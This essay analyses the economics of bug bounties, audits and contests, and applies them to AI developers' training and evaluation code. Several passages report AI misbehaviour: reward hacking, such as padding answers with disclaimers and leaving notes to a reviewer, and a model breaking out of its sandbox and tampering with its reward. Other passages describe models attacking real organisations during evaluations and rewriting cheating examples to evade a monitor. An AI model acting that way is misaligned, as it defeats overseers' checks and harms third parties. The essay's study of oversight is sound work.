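Another explanation comes from interviews with 25 software testers and hackers, which Votipka and colleagues published in 2018 and Votipka (2019) describes. Both groups looked for flaws in much the same way but got different results, mostly because the breadth of their experience differed. *Vulnerability Detection is Just the Beginning* (2021) adds that the interviews pointed to an advantage in mixing people with varied experience. Twenty-five interviews are too few to measure that advantage, but they fit Maillart and colleagues' finding that newcomers to bounty programmes succeeded after others had got stuck.

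### How often a second person finds the same flaw

A reward is partly wasted if an employee would soon have found the flaw anyway, or if no attacker would ever have found it. Atefi and colleagues couldn't observe either directly, so they counted rediscoveries, in which a second person independently reported the same flaw.

| | Chromium, stable | Chromium, development | Firefox, stable | Firefox, development |
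|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws that someone rediscovered | 8.6% | 4.3% | 9.3% | 12.4% |
| Outside reporters | 1,297 | 198 | 413 | 285 |
| Average days until a fix | 81 | 12 | 74 | 103 |

Allowing for time and people, the Chromium figures suggest that flaws are easier to find in development releases than in stable ones. People rediscovered development flaws half as often, but those flaws had less than a sixth as many outside reporters, and developers fixed them in less than a sixth of the time. If both kinds were equally hard to find, rediscoveries in development releases would have been much rarer. Atefi and colleagues conclude that development removes many of the easy flaws before the public gets the software. Attackers then have to work harder, a benefit that doesn't show up in a simple count of reports.

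Rediscoveries were most common in the first days after a report and then tailed off slowly. So the supply of easy flaws seems limited, and harder ones can stay hidden for a long time. The team suggests steering hunters towards development releases, to catch more of the easy flaws before they reach the public.

Attackers' choices are harder to study because the team could identify only 37 flaws in Chromium and 18 in Firefox that attackers had exploited. All the Chromium flaws affected stable releases. In Firefox, attackers most often exploited flaws in a component that outsiders rarely reported on, but with 18 cases this could easily be chance.

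### From browsers to machine learning code

The finding that insiders and outsiders complement each other probably applies to AI companies too. Rai reports in *OpenAI tightens AI safety rules as Claude exposes flaws in its systems* that when Hacktron's researchers broke into OpenAI, they started with a flaw in Discourse, the software behind OpenAI's community forum. Login tokens they obtained through the forum also worked for ChatGPT and GitHub, and the researchers used them to propose a change to OpenAI's private code. An engineer assigned to review that code would have had little reason to look at the forum.

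Chromium's split between outside and internal reports is unlikely to carry over to AI infrastructure. Browser hunters can read nearly all the source code and test it on a laptop, which helps explain why they supplied almost half of Chromium's reports. They can do neither with a private training system, so insiders have to find a much larger share of its flaws. The kinds of flaw will also differ. Most of the browser reports concerned C++, where memory errors are common, while much machine learning code is in Python, where unsafe file loading and missing access checks are more of a problem.

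Rediscovery rates may be the least transferable result. A flaw in private code is hidden from most attackers until someone steals the code. After that, an attacker can search the code as easily as an employee can. AI tools may also have made rediscovery more common since 2022, if many people now run similar searches.

Private training code changes constantly and never has a public release, so it resembles a browser's development version more than its stable one. If it also has many flaws that are easy to find, regular internal review should catch many of them cheaply.

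### OpenAI's security sprint

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI took engineers away from their usual work to look for flaws. The Tribune's *OpenAI partners with security firms to strengthen AI-powered cyber defence* says the company assigned 25% of its product engineers to finding and fixing them. It is unclear how much time they spent on this. TechRadar's *Traditional cyber defenses alone are no longer sufficient* says only that they set aside some time, while a Reuters source said that in August OpenAI moved about a quarter of the engineers who run production systems. OpenAI's own account, *The defender's window is closing*, says more than 250 people covered over 100 service areas.

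OpenAI told staff that the sprint came before everything except critical business operations. In Holmström and Milgrom's terms, this instruction temporarily removed the reward for feature work that competes with review.

Teams at OpenAI closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day, before the company had finished listing its systems. OpenAI was also collecting existing findings into one shared list at the time, so it probably knew about at least some of the 53 already. If so, those issues had stayed open because nobody had time to fix them, as one would expect where engineers are normally accountable for features.

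The sprint grew into what OpenAI calls a Defense Factory, a continuous version of the same work in which AI agents do most of the routine tasks. First, agents list the company's systems and who is responsible for each. They then search the code for possible flaws and try to reproduce each one in an isolated copy of the software. Confirmed flaws go to the responsible team with evidence. An agent then writes and tests a patch. People review important changes and check that the fix works after deployment.

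| Measure | OpenAI's result |
|---|---|
| Findings that duplicated another | 37% |
| Findings that agents reproduced on running software | 19.5% |
| False positives after this test | 0.81% |
| Assignments to a team that were accepted | 90.6% |
| Fixes that engineers later withdrew | 0.53% |

Only about one finding in five reproduced, but the rest weren't all false. Some tests failed because the software lacked a component or had the wrong settings, and the team had to learn to tell those cases from real failures. Fewer than one in 100 of the findings that did reproduce were wrong, so an engineer who receives one can start on the repair without wondering whether the flaw exists, and can warn a colleague with much less fear of a false alarm.

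The withdrawal rate may not capture every failed fix. Engineers withdraw a fix when it breaks something, but they may not notice one that breaks nothing and leaves the flaw in place. OpenAI found that some patches had been added to the code but had not reached all the machines that needed them.

OpenAI hasn't published the total number of findings, how many were severe or how many it has fixed. The results show that the filtering worked by OpenAI's own measures, but they don't show how much safer the company became or what the engineers' time cost. OpenAI is planning another sprint, this time with outside researchers.

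### Faster searches and slower repairs

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, tried a small version of this on his personal website. ChatGPT found 13 security issues in about 15 minutes and spent another hour fixing them, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* (2026). The repairs took about four times as long as the search, even on a site with one owner and no customers. A company also has to find the right team, test the patch against other software and install it everywhere.

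OpenAI said in a June 2026 announcement, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI expands 'Daybreak' cyber program*, "Vulnerability reports, on their own, do not protect anyone." If AI tools find 60 real flaws a week and engineers can repair 40, the backlog grows by 20 a week. After half a year it reaches 520 flaws, and a new report waits 13 weeks for repair. Doubling the number of searches would only lengthen the queue. The backlog is also dangerous because an intruder who reads it gets a list of working attacks.

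In October 2026 an OpenAI pipeline reproduced 1,724 flaws in Linux, the operating system that most AI servers use, within 30 hours and turned 948 of them into attacks that give an ordinary user full control of the machine, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI says its AI pipeline found, patched 948 Linux security flaws* (2026). The pipeline also writes patches, but a person reviews each attack and patch before the report goes to Linux's maintainers. If that took two hours per flaw, one reviewer would need about 47 working weeks for the 948. The published numbers count attacks but not the patches that the maintainers have accepted.

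Open-source projects have seen the same imbalance. Engineers from Trail of Bits used OpenAI's models to find hundreds of security issues in 19 projects, but had merged only dozens of patches when OpenAI published *Patch the Planet*. Many of the other issues were still going through coordinated disclosure. Filtering like GitHub's and Microsoft's reduces the number of reports, but somebody still has to fix the flaws that remain.

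A company that owns its code can act faster because it doesn't have to wait for a volunteer. OpenAI's *Defense Factory playbook* cites the finance company Ramp, which fixed about 100 issues in six days with AI-written patches that people reviewed.

Public records don't yet show repairs slowing down. In *SoK*, a preprint that draws on more than 300,000 vulnerability records and about 1,400 disclosure timelines, Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) found that disclosed flaws more than doubled in 2026, but the time from report to fix hadn't changed noticeably. Maintainers may have repaired twice as many flaws, or the slowest repairs may be missing from the data because they aren't finished. Public records also contain little information about backlogs inside companies.

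About half of the AI-written patches in the 1Password study left the flaw exploitable, and only about 31% were sound. If checking a patch takes an hour, finding each sound one takes 3.3 hours of review, which costs about $245 at $75 an hour. Lbath and colleagues cite an older study in which about 7% of 4,080 security fixes failed to remove the flaw completely. The two studies used different software and methods, but the gap is wide enough to justify more suspicion of AI patches.

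The Defense Factory's tests should catch some bad patches by repeating the original attack on the patched software. They are less likely to catch a patch that blocks that attack but still allows a slightly different one.

Verified repairs are now a better measure of a security team's work than findings, because a team credited for findings can produce as many as it likes. But a team credited for closing issues has a reason to close them with shallow patches, which is the multitask problem again. Someone who neither wrote the patch nor gains from closing the issue should therefore test the repair.

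## Flaws in training and evaluation code that outsiders cannot see

OpenAI's Defense Factory can test a patch by repeating the original attack. But many flaws in training and evaluation code involve no attack. The program runs to the end and produces a wrong result.

A reward function, for example, can score the wrong thing. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a reward meant to encourage honesty, which the model Claude Mythos Preview learned to earn by adding many disclaimers.

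A grader can also receive data it shouldn't. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and safety researchers read that text for signs of bad intent. If the grader also receives that text, training can favour reasoning that merely looks good, so the researchers can no longer take it at face value.

Test data can leak into training. Suppose a model can answer 60% of a 500-question test, and 50 of the questions end up in its training data with their answers. If the model memorises all 50, its score rises to 64% without it learning anything useful. Anthropic uses canary strings, unique markers that let a filter recognise a test file, to keep public test sets out of training. A copy of the questions without the marker could still get past the filter.

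Flaws in evaluation code can also put third parties at risk. If a cybersecurity test that should run in a sealed environment is connected to the internet, the model can attack a real company while its developer thinks the target is made up.

### Why nobody notices

A crash in a training program prompts someone to investigate, but a faulty grader can go unnoticed because it still returns a score for every answer. The average score may even rise faster than usual because the model has found an easy way to get high scores. Customers can't report the problem at this stage because they haven't used the model yet. After its release, users may notice odd behavior, but they can't tell which grader caused it.

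Wrong results can also reach the public. In May 2025 the system card for Claude Opus 4, the safety document that accompanied the model, gave incorrect figures for a test called Claude Code Impossible Tasks. Anthropic (2025) published the correct figures elsewhere on 5 August and corrected the card on 2 September.

### Three errors at Anthropic

Anthropic disclosed three larger problems in 2026. Its accounts mention no reward for finding any of them.

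| Flaw | Who found it, and how | How long it ran |
|---|---|---|
| Reward code could read the model's reasoning | Anthropic, which traced it to several wrong settings | Through the training of at least three models |
| A model could earn rewards by cheating | Anthropic, from odd notes in the model's work | At least three days of training |
| Evaluations had an open internet connection | Anthropic, in a review of old transcripts | From April to late July 2026 |

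Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) reports that an error gave reward code access to Mythos Preview's reasoning in about 8% of its reinforcement learning episodes (attempts at a task). The error was limited to office work, operating a computer through its screen, and some science and engineering tasks. It also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic doesn't know whether it changed how Mythos Preview reasons.

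A few hours of work should have been enough to notice the error in the two earlier models, according to the safety research group Redwood Research in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (CoT, or chain of thought, is the model's written reasoning). Redwood admits that it is speculating about what happened inside Anthropic, but the arithmetic supports its claim. If 8% of episodes were faulty, someone who read what the reward code received in 100 random episodes would have had about a one in 4,200 chance of missing the error.

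Reading random samples is a poor way to find rarer errors. Redwood points to a separate mistake that exposed the reasoning in fewer than one in 10,000 samples from Opus 4.6's training. Someone would have to read about 30,000 samples for a 95% chance of catching an error that rare. An automatic test would be cheaper, and could change only the reasoning in an episode and check whether the reward changes. Redwood thinks a fairly reliable checking process would take a couple of person-weeks to build, which is about $6,000 at $75 an hour.

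Anthropic discovered the cheating in February 2026, when it noticed that Mythos Preview was leaving notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. Anthropic discarded three days of training and restarted from an earlier checkpoint. But by spring its teams were producing training environments (tasks with their tools and graders) faster than reviewers could check them. In April it paused all changes to active environments for about a month, and flagged over 10% of them for problems such as broken tasks and rewards that a model could earn by cheating.

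Anthropic trained a model on 80 flawed environments to see how much harm such flaws can do. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward function. It misbehaved less before this training. Because the training concentrated many flawed environments together, the experiment can't show how much damage one bad grader does among many good ones.

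Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models got into the systems of three real organisations during tests in which they had to break into fictional companies. Anthropic had told the models in its prompts that there was no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that provided the test environment, had left a connection open. In one test, the fictional target shared its name with a real website, and the model reached a database containing several hundred rows of the real company's data. In another, a model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems.

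Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, and had found all three incidents by the next day. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular had known about the open connection. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed the break-ins either.

The incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed, or about one in 23,500. Before July, Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts. A review of a random tenth of these runs would have had a 53% chance of missing all six.

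Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' training. A month later it also blamed the models for explaining away evidence that the targets were real and for taking harmful actions to complete a narrow task, so closing the connection fixed only part of the problem.

All three cases come from one developer, which may reflect its openness more than the quality of its code. Even so, outsiders have mostly had to rely on its word. US congressman Rep. Casar complained in a letter that Anthropic had not released the incident logs he had asked for (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). Anthropic had promised to publish one redacted transcript and said releasing more at that stage could expose the affected organisations. It also planned to let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examine all the logs.

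### Why an ordinary bounty fails

An outsider who can't open the training code has almost no chance of finding a flaw in it, so p in the hunter's formula is close to zero and no realistic reward would make the search worthwhile. If the chance is one in a million, a $1 million reward is worth at most a dollar per search.

A bounty hunter who learned of a flaw would still struggle to prove it. Anyone with a chat window can demonstrate a jailbreak. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025), for example, offered $25,000 for the first prompt that got the model to answer ten forbidden questions. A bounty hunter can't demonstrate a flawed grader this way, and showing that it changed the finished model could take a second training run with the flaw removed.

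The bounty hunter and the developer would also have trouble agreeing on how severe a flaw is. Anthropic knows which kinds of task exposed the model's reasoning, but it can't say how much harm this did. A programme could base payments on the share of episodes affected, which is easier to measure. But that share is a poor guide to harm if errors near the end of training have an especially strong influence, as Redwood suspects.

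Anthropic removes some details of its training from public reports to protect its intellectual property. A public bounty would give those details to competitors, and even a published list of the graders a company has fixed could reveal how it trains its models.

No public programme that pays outsiders to inspect a frontier developer's private training code has come to light. One may exist by private invitation.

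### Protected time and rewards for staff

Anthropic's freeze in April gave the people who built the environments time to test and repair them. Without such a pause, checking competes with new work for staff time, as the multitask result predicts.

The same spring, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new features. Teams had to meet set criteria before they could return to their old work. Anthropic says it overlooked evaluations in this effort, especially those run by third parties. The tests with the open connection took place in the same months. A developer that sets aside time like this could let staff use part of it to follow up their own suspicions, instead of assigning all of it in advance, so that the work is more likely to reach areas the plan missed.

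Rewards for staff have a particular use here because reporting these flaws can be unwelcome. An employee who discovers that test data leaked into training has to tell colleagues that their new model is worse than they thought. An occasional award could partly make up for that discomfort and, as with ordinary bugs, would be safer than paying for each flaw.

### Planted faults

A developer can also test its reviewers by giving them known faults and seeing which ones they catch. Anthropic did this with the software that monitors its reinforcement learning. The monitor detected about 90% of a varied set of known cheating methods often enough to raise a severe warning. One method it missed was stating a wrong answer so confidently that a grading model accepted it.

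Anthropic then had Mythos Preview rewrite examples of cheating to make them harder to detect. After one attempt, the monitor still gave a severe warning for every method. When the model could see the monitor's reasoning and try up to 50 times, about 40% of the methods avoided a severe warning. Anthropic considers the second test unrealistically hard because Anthropic doesn't train its models against the monitor.

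These tests covered the software but not the people who act on its warnings. Anthropic found that human reviewers had dismissed some genuine warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for longer. If the monitor catches 90% of faults and reviewers wrongly dismiss 30% of its warnings, only 63% of faults get fixed. A developer should therefore plant some faults, test the whole process on them, including the human decision, and remove them before training starts. Reviewers mustn't know which faults are planted, or they may take extra care over those.

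A good score on finding planted faults mainly shows that reviewers can recognise familiar mistakes. The planted faults might never have included the open internet connection, because neither Anthropic nor Irregular had thought to look for one.

### Evaluators inside the company

Outsiders can find unfamiliar mistakes if the developer gives them access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that they need this access early. Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its release, but the problems behind the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development.

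In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), METR will publish its conclusions about risk, but commercially sensitive training information will stay private.

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that assessors can see source code and training and evaluation data if their work requires it. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will help OpenAI's researchers debug models during training. Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

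The fourth group comes from Apollo Research, whose *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six people will work inside OpenAI for four months. If they work full-time, that is about 100 person-weeks, compared with nine for the ExecuTorch audit. One of their questions is whether training rewards models for undermining human control. But they will study the model's behaviour, so they may never read a grader's code unless the behaviour leads them to it.

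Reviewers need enough time on site because there is so much to read. After the Hugging Face attack, two METR employees and another researcher had six days at OpenAI. They had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, whose results were often wrong or incomplete, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

Mother Jones also criticises the terms of the new assessments. OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, and it chooses which employees Apollo may interview. Transluce has access only to models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved. METR had said in October that evaluators should ideally have the same access to training code as an employee doing similar research.

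*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September. Apollo did negotiate the right to explain publicly what limited its work. Readers can use such an explanation, like an auditor's record of what was examined, to avoid mistaking an unexamined system for a sound one.

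Money can compromise evaluators as it can auditors. Anthropic says its evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they assess. Yet it pays one of its evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture, and the two already run a joint business group, Tom's Guide reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they examine. That seems sensible, because an evaluator with a large consulting contract could lose much more than its evaluation fee over an unwelcome finding.

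### Paying for errors in a public exam

When a test is public, outsiders can check it without permission. In early 2025, Scale AI, which supplies training data, and the non-profit Center for AI Safety published Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. They offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500, a total of $500,000.

The organisers wanted questions that AI models couldn't answer, and searching for such questions tends to favour ones whose official answers are wrong. Suppose five of 100 submitted questions have a wrong official answer, and models solve 76 of the other 95. Removing the solved questions leaves 24, of which five, or 21%, have a wrong official answer.

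Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety later ran a bounty for errors until 21 March 2025. It covered major errors in questions and answers but not typos, and only the first person to report an error could be paid. Employees and contractors of both organisations were excluded. The organisers alone decided what was valid, guaranteed no reward and announced no amounts, so a hunter couldn't estimate v or R. They promised a public list of errors under review, which could save hunters from working on duplicates.

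Many errors seem to have survived the bounty. FutureHouse, which builds AI research agents, later estimated that about 29% of the biology and chemistry questions had wrong or misleading answers. The original reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The organisers later checked too and estimated an error rate of 18%. Experts often disagree about questions this hard, so neither figure is exact.

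A useful bounty would have to pay for slower work. If an expert paid $75 an hour needs three hours to check a question, each check costs $225. At an error rate of 18%, finding one error costs $1,250 on average, before accounting for duplicate or rejected reports. That may well be worth paying for a test that companies use to compare their best models.

Publishing all the questions would let outsiders check every answer, but the questions could then leak more easily into training data. The organisers therefore kept a small set private, which meant outsiders could not check those questions for errors.

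## What the same budget buys under each arrangement

Under the earlier assumptions, finding one wrong answer in Humanity's Last Exam would cost about $1,250. A developer could calculate the cost per flaw for each way of searching its software and choose the cheapest, but the comparison is fair only if each group searched similar software and counted flaws the same way, which seldom happens.

### Why raw counts mislead

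The delivery company Postmates paid hunters $26,124 for 75 flaws in the first week of its bounty, an average of $348 each, as Walshe and Simpson report in *An Empirical Study of Bug Bounty Programs*. Early reports tend to cover the obvious flaws, so the same hunters would probably have found fewer, and looked less skilled, if they had started a year later.

Severity counts are also hard to compare. In the data from Atefi and colleagues, Firefox has 1,420 critical reports and Chromium only 309, although Chromium has four times as many reports overall. Some of this gap may come from the software itself. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) attributed a similar, earlier gap to how the two browsers are built. But Mozilla and Google also define severity differently, so nobody can tell from the counts how much of the gap is due to the software.

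The total also depends on whether people count repeat findings of the same flaw. *MobileCybench* (2026), a test of AI agents on mobile apps, lists 77 test configurations in which an agent triggered a flaw, but only 19 different flaws. Zellic, a security firm that helps run contests, warns that some contest platforms advertise hundreds of high-severity findings and include duplicates in the number.

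Four measures make a fairer comparison.

| Measure | How to calculate it | What can distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per confirmed flaw | Fees, rewards and checking costs, divided by the number of different flaws confirmed | Earlier searches, or many trivial flaws |
| Severity | The number of flaws at each level, on one scale | Reviewers who know which ratings save money |
| Share of code examined | Code that someone read or tested, divided by all the code in scope | Skimming counts as much as careful reading |
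| Time to repair | Days from the report until the fix reaches the machines in use | Unfinished repairs drop out of the average |

A developer that uses both a bounty and an audit can have one team rate all the findings without knowing where each came from. The third measure is harder to apply, because bounty hunters don't usually report which code they read without finding a flaw.

### Planted faults

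How well a search has gone depends on how many flaws there were to find, since finding 30 of 35 is much better than finding 30 of 300. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) describes two ways to estimate the total.

The first way to estimate how many flaws auditors missed is to plant faults, as Anthropic did to test its training monitor. If a developer plants 20 faults and the auditors find 12, they have detected 60%. If they also find 30 real flaws, the software probably had about 50, of which they missed about 20.

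Planted faults show how many real flaws auditors missed only if both are equally hard to find. If auditors detect 60% of planted faults but only 30% of real flaws, and they find 30 real flaws, the method estimates that they missed 20 when they actually missed 70 of 100. A developer can avoid inventing faults by using a version of the software with real flaws it already knows about. The agents in *MobileCybench* recovered 19 of 24 such flaws, or 79%, but the researchers had found 23 of the 24 themselves, so the list may lean towards flaws that are easy to find.

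Planted faults can also attract hunters. In *Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch*, Gersbach, Pitsuwan and Blieske (2024) model a bounty in which hunters search only if their expected reward exceeds their cost. A prize for finding a planted fault makes searching less risky, because that fault certainly exists and a real one may not. In one of their examples, two invited hunters look for a flaw that has a 50% chance of existing. With the same limit on prize money, adding a planted fault raises each hunter's chance of taking part from 12% to 22% and the organiser's expected gain by about a quarter. The benefit is greatest when the organiser places a high value on finding real flaws or has little to spend. They did not test the model on real hunters.

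In the model, an organiser who plants faults to attract hunters does best with a single fault that is as easy to find as possible. Such a fault is a poor way to measure the hunters, because if every hunter finds it, the organiser learns nothing about how many hard flaws they missed.

Even an easy planted fault can show whether anyone looked. If half of all hunters would find and report the fault, there is only about a 3% chance that none of five hunters working separately would report it. Gersbach and colleagues also suggest giving priority to reports from people who found the planted fault, since they are more likely to be competent.

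A dishonest developer might call a real flaw "planted" in order to pay less for it. To rule this out, the developer can publish a digital fingerprint of the planted flaw before the search starts, then reveal the flaw after it ends so anyone can check that the two match. The flaw should be planted in a test copy, because one in a live inference server would help attackers too.

### Two searches that overlap

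The second method needs two teams to search the same code separately, but no planted faults. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by tagging some, releasing them and counting the tags in a second catch. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) mentions that people have also used the method to estimate the number of faults in large programs.

Let n₁ and n₂ be the numbers of flaws that the two teams find, and m the number that both find. The total N is roughly

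N ≈ n₁n₂/m

If one team finds 30 flaws and a second finds 20, including six that the first team found, the second team has found 20% of the first team's flaws. If it also found 20% of all the flaws, the total is 30 × 20 / 6 = 100. Together the teams found 44 different flaws, so about 56 remain.

An overlap of six flaws is small enough for chance to affect the estimate substantially. The estimate would be 150 with four flaws in common and 75 with eight.

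The formula also depends on several assumptions:

- The code stays the same, and nobody fixes the first team's flaws before the second team searches.
- Finding a flaw doesn't make the other team any more or less likely to find it.
- All flaws are about equally easy to find.
- Reviewers can tell when two reports describe the same flaw.

Shared tools break the second assumption. Suppose there are 100 flaws, and both teams run the same scanner, which finds the same ten for each. The first team finds another 20 by hand and the second another ten, with two in common. The teams still have 30 and 20 finds, but they share 12, so the estimate falls to 50. Having found 38 different flaws between them, they would think only 12 remain when there are 62.

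Two teams that use the same AI model could make this mistake even without sharing a scanner, because the model may lead both to the same kinds of flaw. Easy flaws cause a similar error because both teams tend to find them. If the teams divide the code between them, their findings overlap too little and the estimate is too high.

Fuzzing is especially unsuitable. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) points out that it is often unclear whether two crashes come from the same flaw, and that the crashes aren't statistically independent.

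The method also requires good records of duplicates. A bounty programme that deletes duplicate reports loses the data for m, and hunters who expect no payment for a duplicate may not report it.

### A $200,000 search of an inference server

Suppose a developer has $200,000 to find flaws in its inference server. Rewards average $4,000, and each report costs $300 to check. These figures are illustrative, but the average reward is close to the $4,175 that Google paid after its 2024 increase. The example leaves out repairs, which cost about the same whoever finds the flaw.

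For a bounty with valid share q, the cost per confirmed flaw is

4,000 + 300/q

If 15% of reports are valid, each flaw costs $6,000 and the $200,000 budget pays for 33. If only 5% are valid, each flaw costs $10,000 and the budget pays for 20, because the developer spends $120,000 checking 400 reports and has $80,000 left for rewards.

At $10,000 a person-week, the budget buys 20 person-weeks of auditing. To match the bounty, the auditors must find 1.65 flaws per person-week in the first case or one in the second.

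The budget pays a salaried reviewer at $75 an hour for about 67 40-hour weeks. If meetings and other work take up 40% of that time, 40 weeks remain, and the reviewer needs to find 0.83 or 0.5 flaws a week. This is half the auditors' target because the reviewer's time costs less. But a developer without a reviewer must first recruit one, and an employee who has read the same code for a year may stop noticing its mistakes.

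In a shared-pot contest, the developer has to set aside money for checking reports. If it expects 200 reports, checking costs $60,000 and leaves a pot of $140,000. Ten equal entrants would then put in a total of $126,000 worth of work, according to the earlier contest model.

| Arrangement | What $200,000 buys | To match 33 flaws | To match 20 flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounty | Rewards and checks until the money runs out | 15% of reports valid | 5% of reports valid |
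| Audit | 20 person-weeks | 1.65 flaws a week | 1 flaw a week |
| Salaried reviewer | 40 weeks of review | 0.83 flaws a week | 0.5 flaws a week |
| Prize contest | A $140,000 pot and 200 checks | 16.5% of reports valid and different | 10% of reports valid and different |

The auditors' targets look easy to meet judging by the ExecuTorch audit, which produced 42 findings in nine person-weeks, or 4.7 a week. At $10,000 a week, each finding would have cost about $2,100. But 19 of the 42 were low severity, and only eight were high severity. Counting only those eight, the audit produced 0.9 findings a week, and each would have cost $11,250.

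The same targets look ambitious compared with what bounty hunters have achieved. In one set of HackerOne data, the top six earners averaged 1.17 flaws a month, or about 0.27 a week, according to Trail of Bits' *On Bounties and Boffins* (2019). Most were probably working in their spare time and without the source code, so the figure is weak evidence of how they would perform as auditors.

The arrangements differ most when there is little to find. A bounty that receives no reports leaves nearly all of the $200,000 unspent. The audit costs the full amount, but the developer learns what the auditors examined. Contests can have a refund clause. Zellic describes prize pots that return part of the money if nobody finds a high-severity flaw, and all of it if nobody finds a medium-severity one either.

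### When severity changes the ranking

Suppose the bounty brings in 33 flaws, of which three are severe, while the audit finds 20, of which eight are severe. Although the bounty finds more flaws, it costs about $67,000 per severe flaw, compared with $25,000 for the audit.

To combine the two, let a severe flaw be worth w minor ones. The bounty scores 3w + 30 and the audit 8w + 12, so the audit scores higher if w is more than 3.6. Bounty prices suggest that w is usually higher than that. Walshe and Simpson found that hunters on HackerOne earned an average of $225 for a low-severity flaw, $2,610 for a high-severity one (about 12 times as much) and $7,924 for a critical one (35 times as much).

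The mix of flaws could just as well favour the bounty. About 28% of the HackerOne reports in that study were rated high or critical, while 19% of the ExecuTorch findings were rated high. Auditors write down minor problems that a bounty hunter might not bother to report. But the two sets of ratings used different scales on different software, so the developer needs to measure the mix on its own server.

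### Browser bounties against salaries

The best-known comparison of bounties with salaried staff is a 2013 study by Finifter and colleagues. Over about three years, Google had paid $580,000 for 501 Chrome flaws, or about $1,160 each, and Mozilla had paid $570,000 for 190 Firefox flaws, or about $3,000 each.

Chrome's bounty program cost $485 a day and Firefox's cost $658, compared with about $500 for one developer on a browser security team, according to SecurityWeek's *Bug Bounty Programs More Cost-Effective Than Hiring Security Experts*. For roughly the price of one employee, Google paid bounties for 371 flaws in stable releases of Chrome, while its most prolific internal researcher found 263. Threatpost's *Researchers Find Bug Bounty Programs Pay Economic Rewards* quotes the study's conclusion that bounties appeared to be "2-100 times more cost effective" than hiring expert researchers.

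The lower end of that range is more believable than the upper end. The totals appear to include only rewards, not the cost of employees' time checking reports. If 15% of reports were valid, checking would nearly triple the cost of a Chrome flaw. The most prolific researcher also did almost as well as the whole bounty, so the bounty's advantage depends heavily on whom a company could hire instead. Finifter and colleagues warned that the balance might differ for other kinds of software and thought that bounties work best for well-known projects. An obscure training library would probably do worse than Chrome.

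Walshe and Simpson repeated the comparison with data on 212 HackerOne programmes from the winter of 2018–19. The average programme spent $83,950 a year on rewards and received 156 valid reports, at $538 each. Hiring a software engineer in London cost $65,133 for the first year, so a year of rewards cost less than hiring two engineers.

How the bounty compares with hiring depends heavily on the salary assumed. At $485 a day, the Chrome bounty cost about $177,000 a year. That is about 1.2 times the $150,000 that Finifter and colleagues allowed for a developer with overheads, but 2.7 times the cost of a London engineer.

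Walshe and Simpson's figure also leaves out the cost of checking reports. Gersbach and colleagues cite a finding that fewer than 25% of reports on the major platforms were valid. At 25%, the average programme would have to check 624 reports a year to find its 156 valid ones. If each report took four hours, checking would take 2,496 hours, or about a year's work for 1.4 engineers. The programme would then cost the same as 2.7 engineers instead of 1.3.

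Bounties could still be good value, but nobody can tell without knowing how many flaws those 2.7 engineers would have found. Walshe and Simpson acknowledge this gap and recommend using bounties alongside other ways of looking for flaws.

### Audits and contests for blockchain code

Smart contracts are programs that run on a blockchain and often control large sums of money. Their developers regularly buy both audits and shared-pot contests, and many of the results are public. Code4rena, a contest platform, has hosted reviews of more than 450 codebases, according to *On the Shoulders of Giants* (2026).

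A contest to find flaws in Fusaka, an upgrade to the Ethereum network, offered $2 million over four weeks. *SPECA* (2026) reports 366 submissions, of which 101 (28%) were valid issues. If the organisers paid out the whole pot, each valid issue cost about $19,800, not counting the cost of checking submissions. At $10,000 a person-week, the same money would have bought 200 person-weeks of auditing, and the auditors would have needed to find only one valid issue every two person-weeks to match the contest.

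An older set of audits looks much cheaper per defect. *What are the Actual Flaws in Important Smart Contracts* (Groce, Feist and colleagues, 2019) reports 246 defects from one firm's audits for 23 clients, or about 11 per client. *Adaptive Plan-Execute Framework for Smart Contract Security Auditing* (2025) lists audit prices from $5,000 to more than $50,000. At those prices, each defect would cost roughly $450 to $4,500.

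However, the Fusaka contest covered 11 separate programs that run the Ethereum network, and an issue had to affect more than a third of the network to count as high severity. Many of the 246 audit defects would have earned little or nothing on that scale, so comparing the two costs doesn't show that audits are better value.

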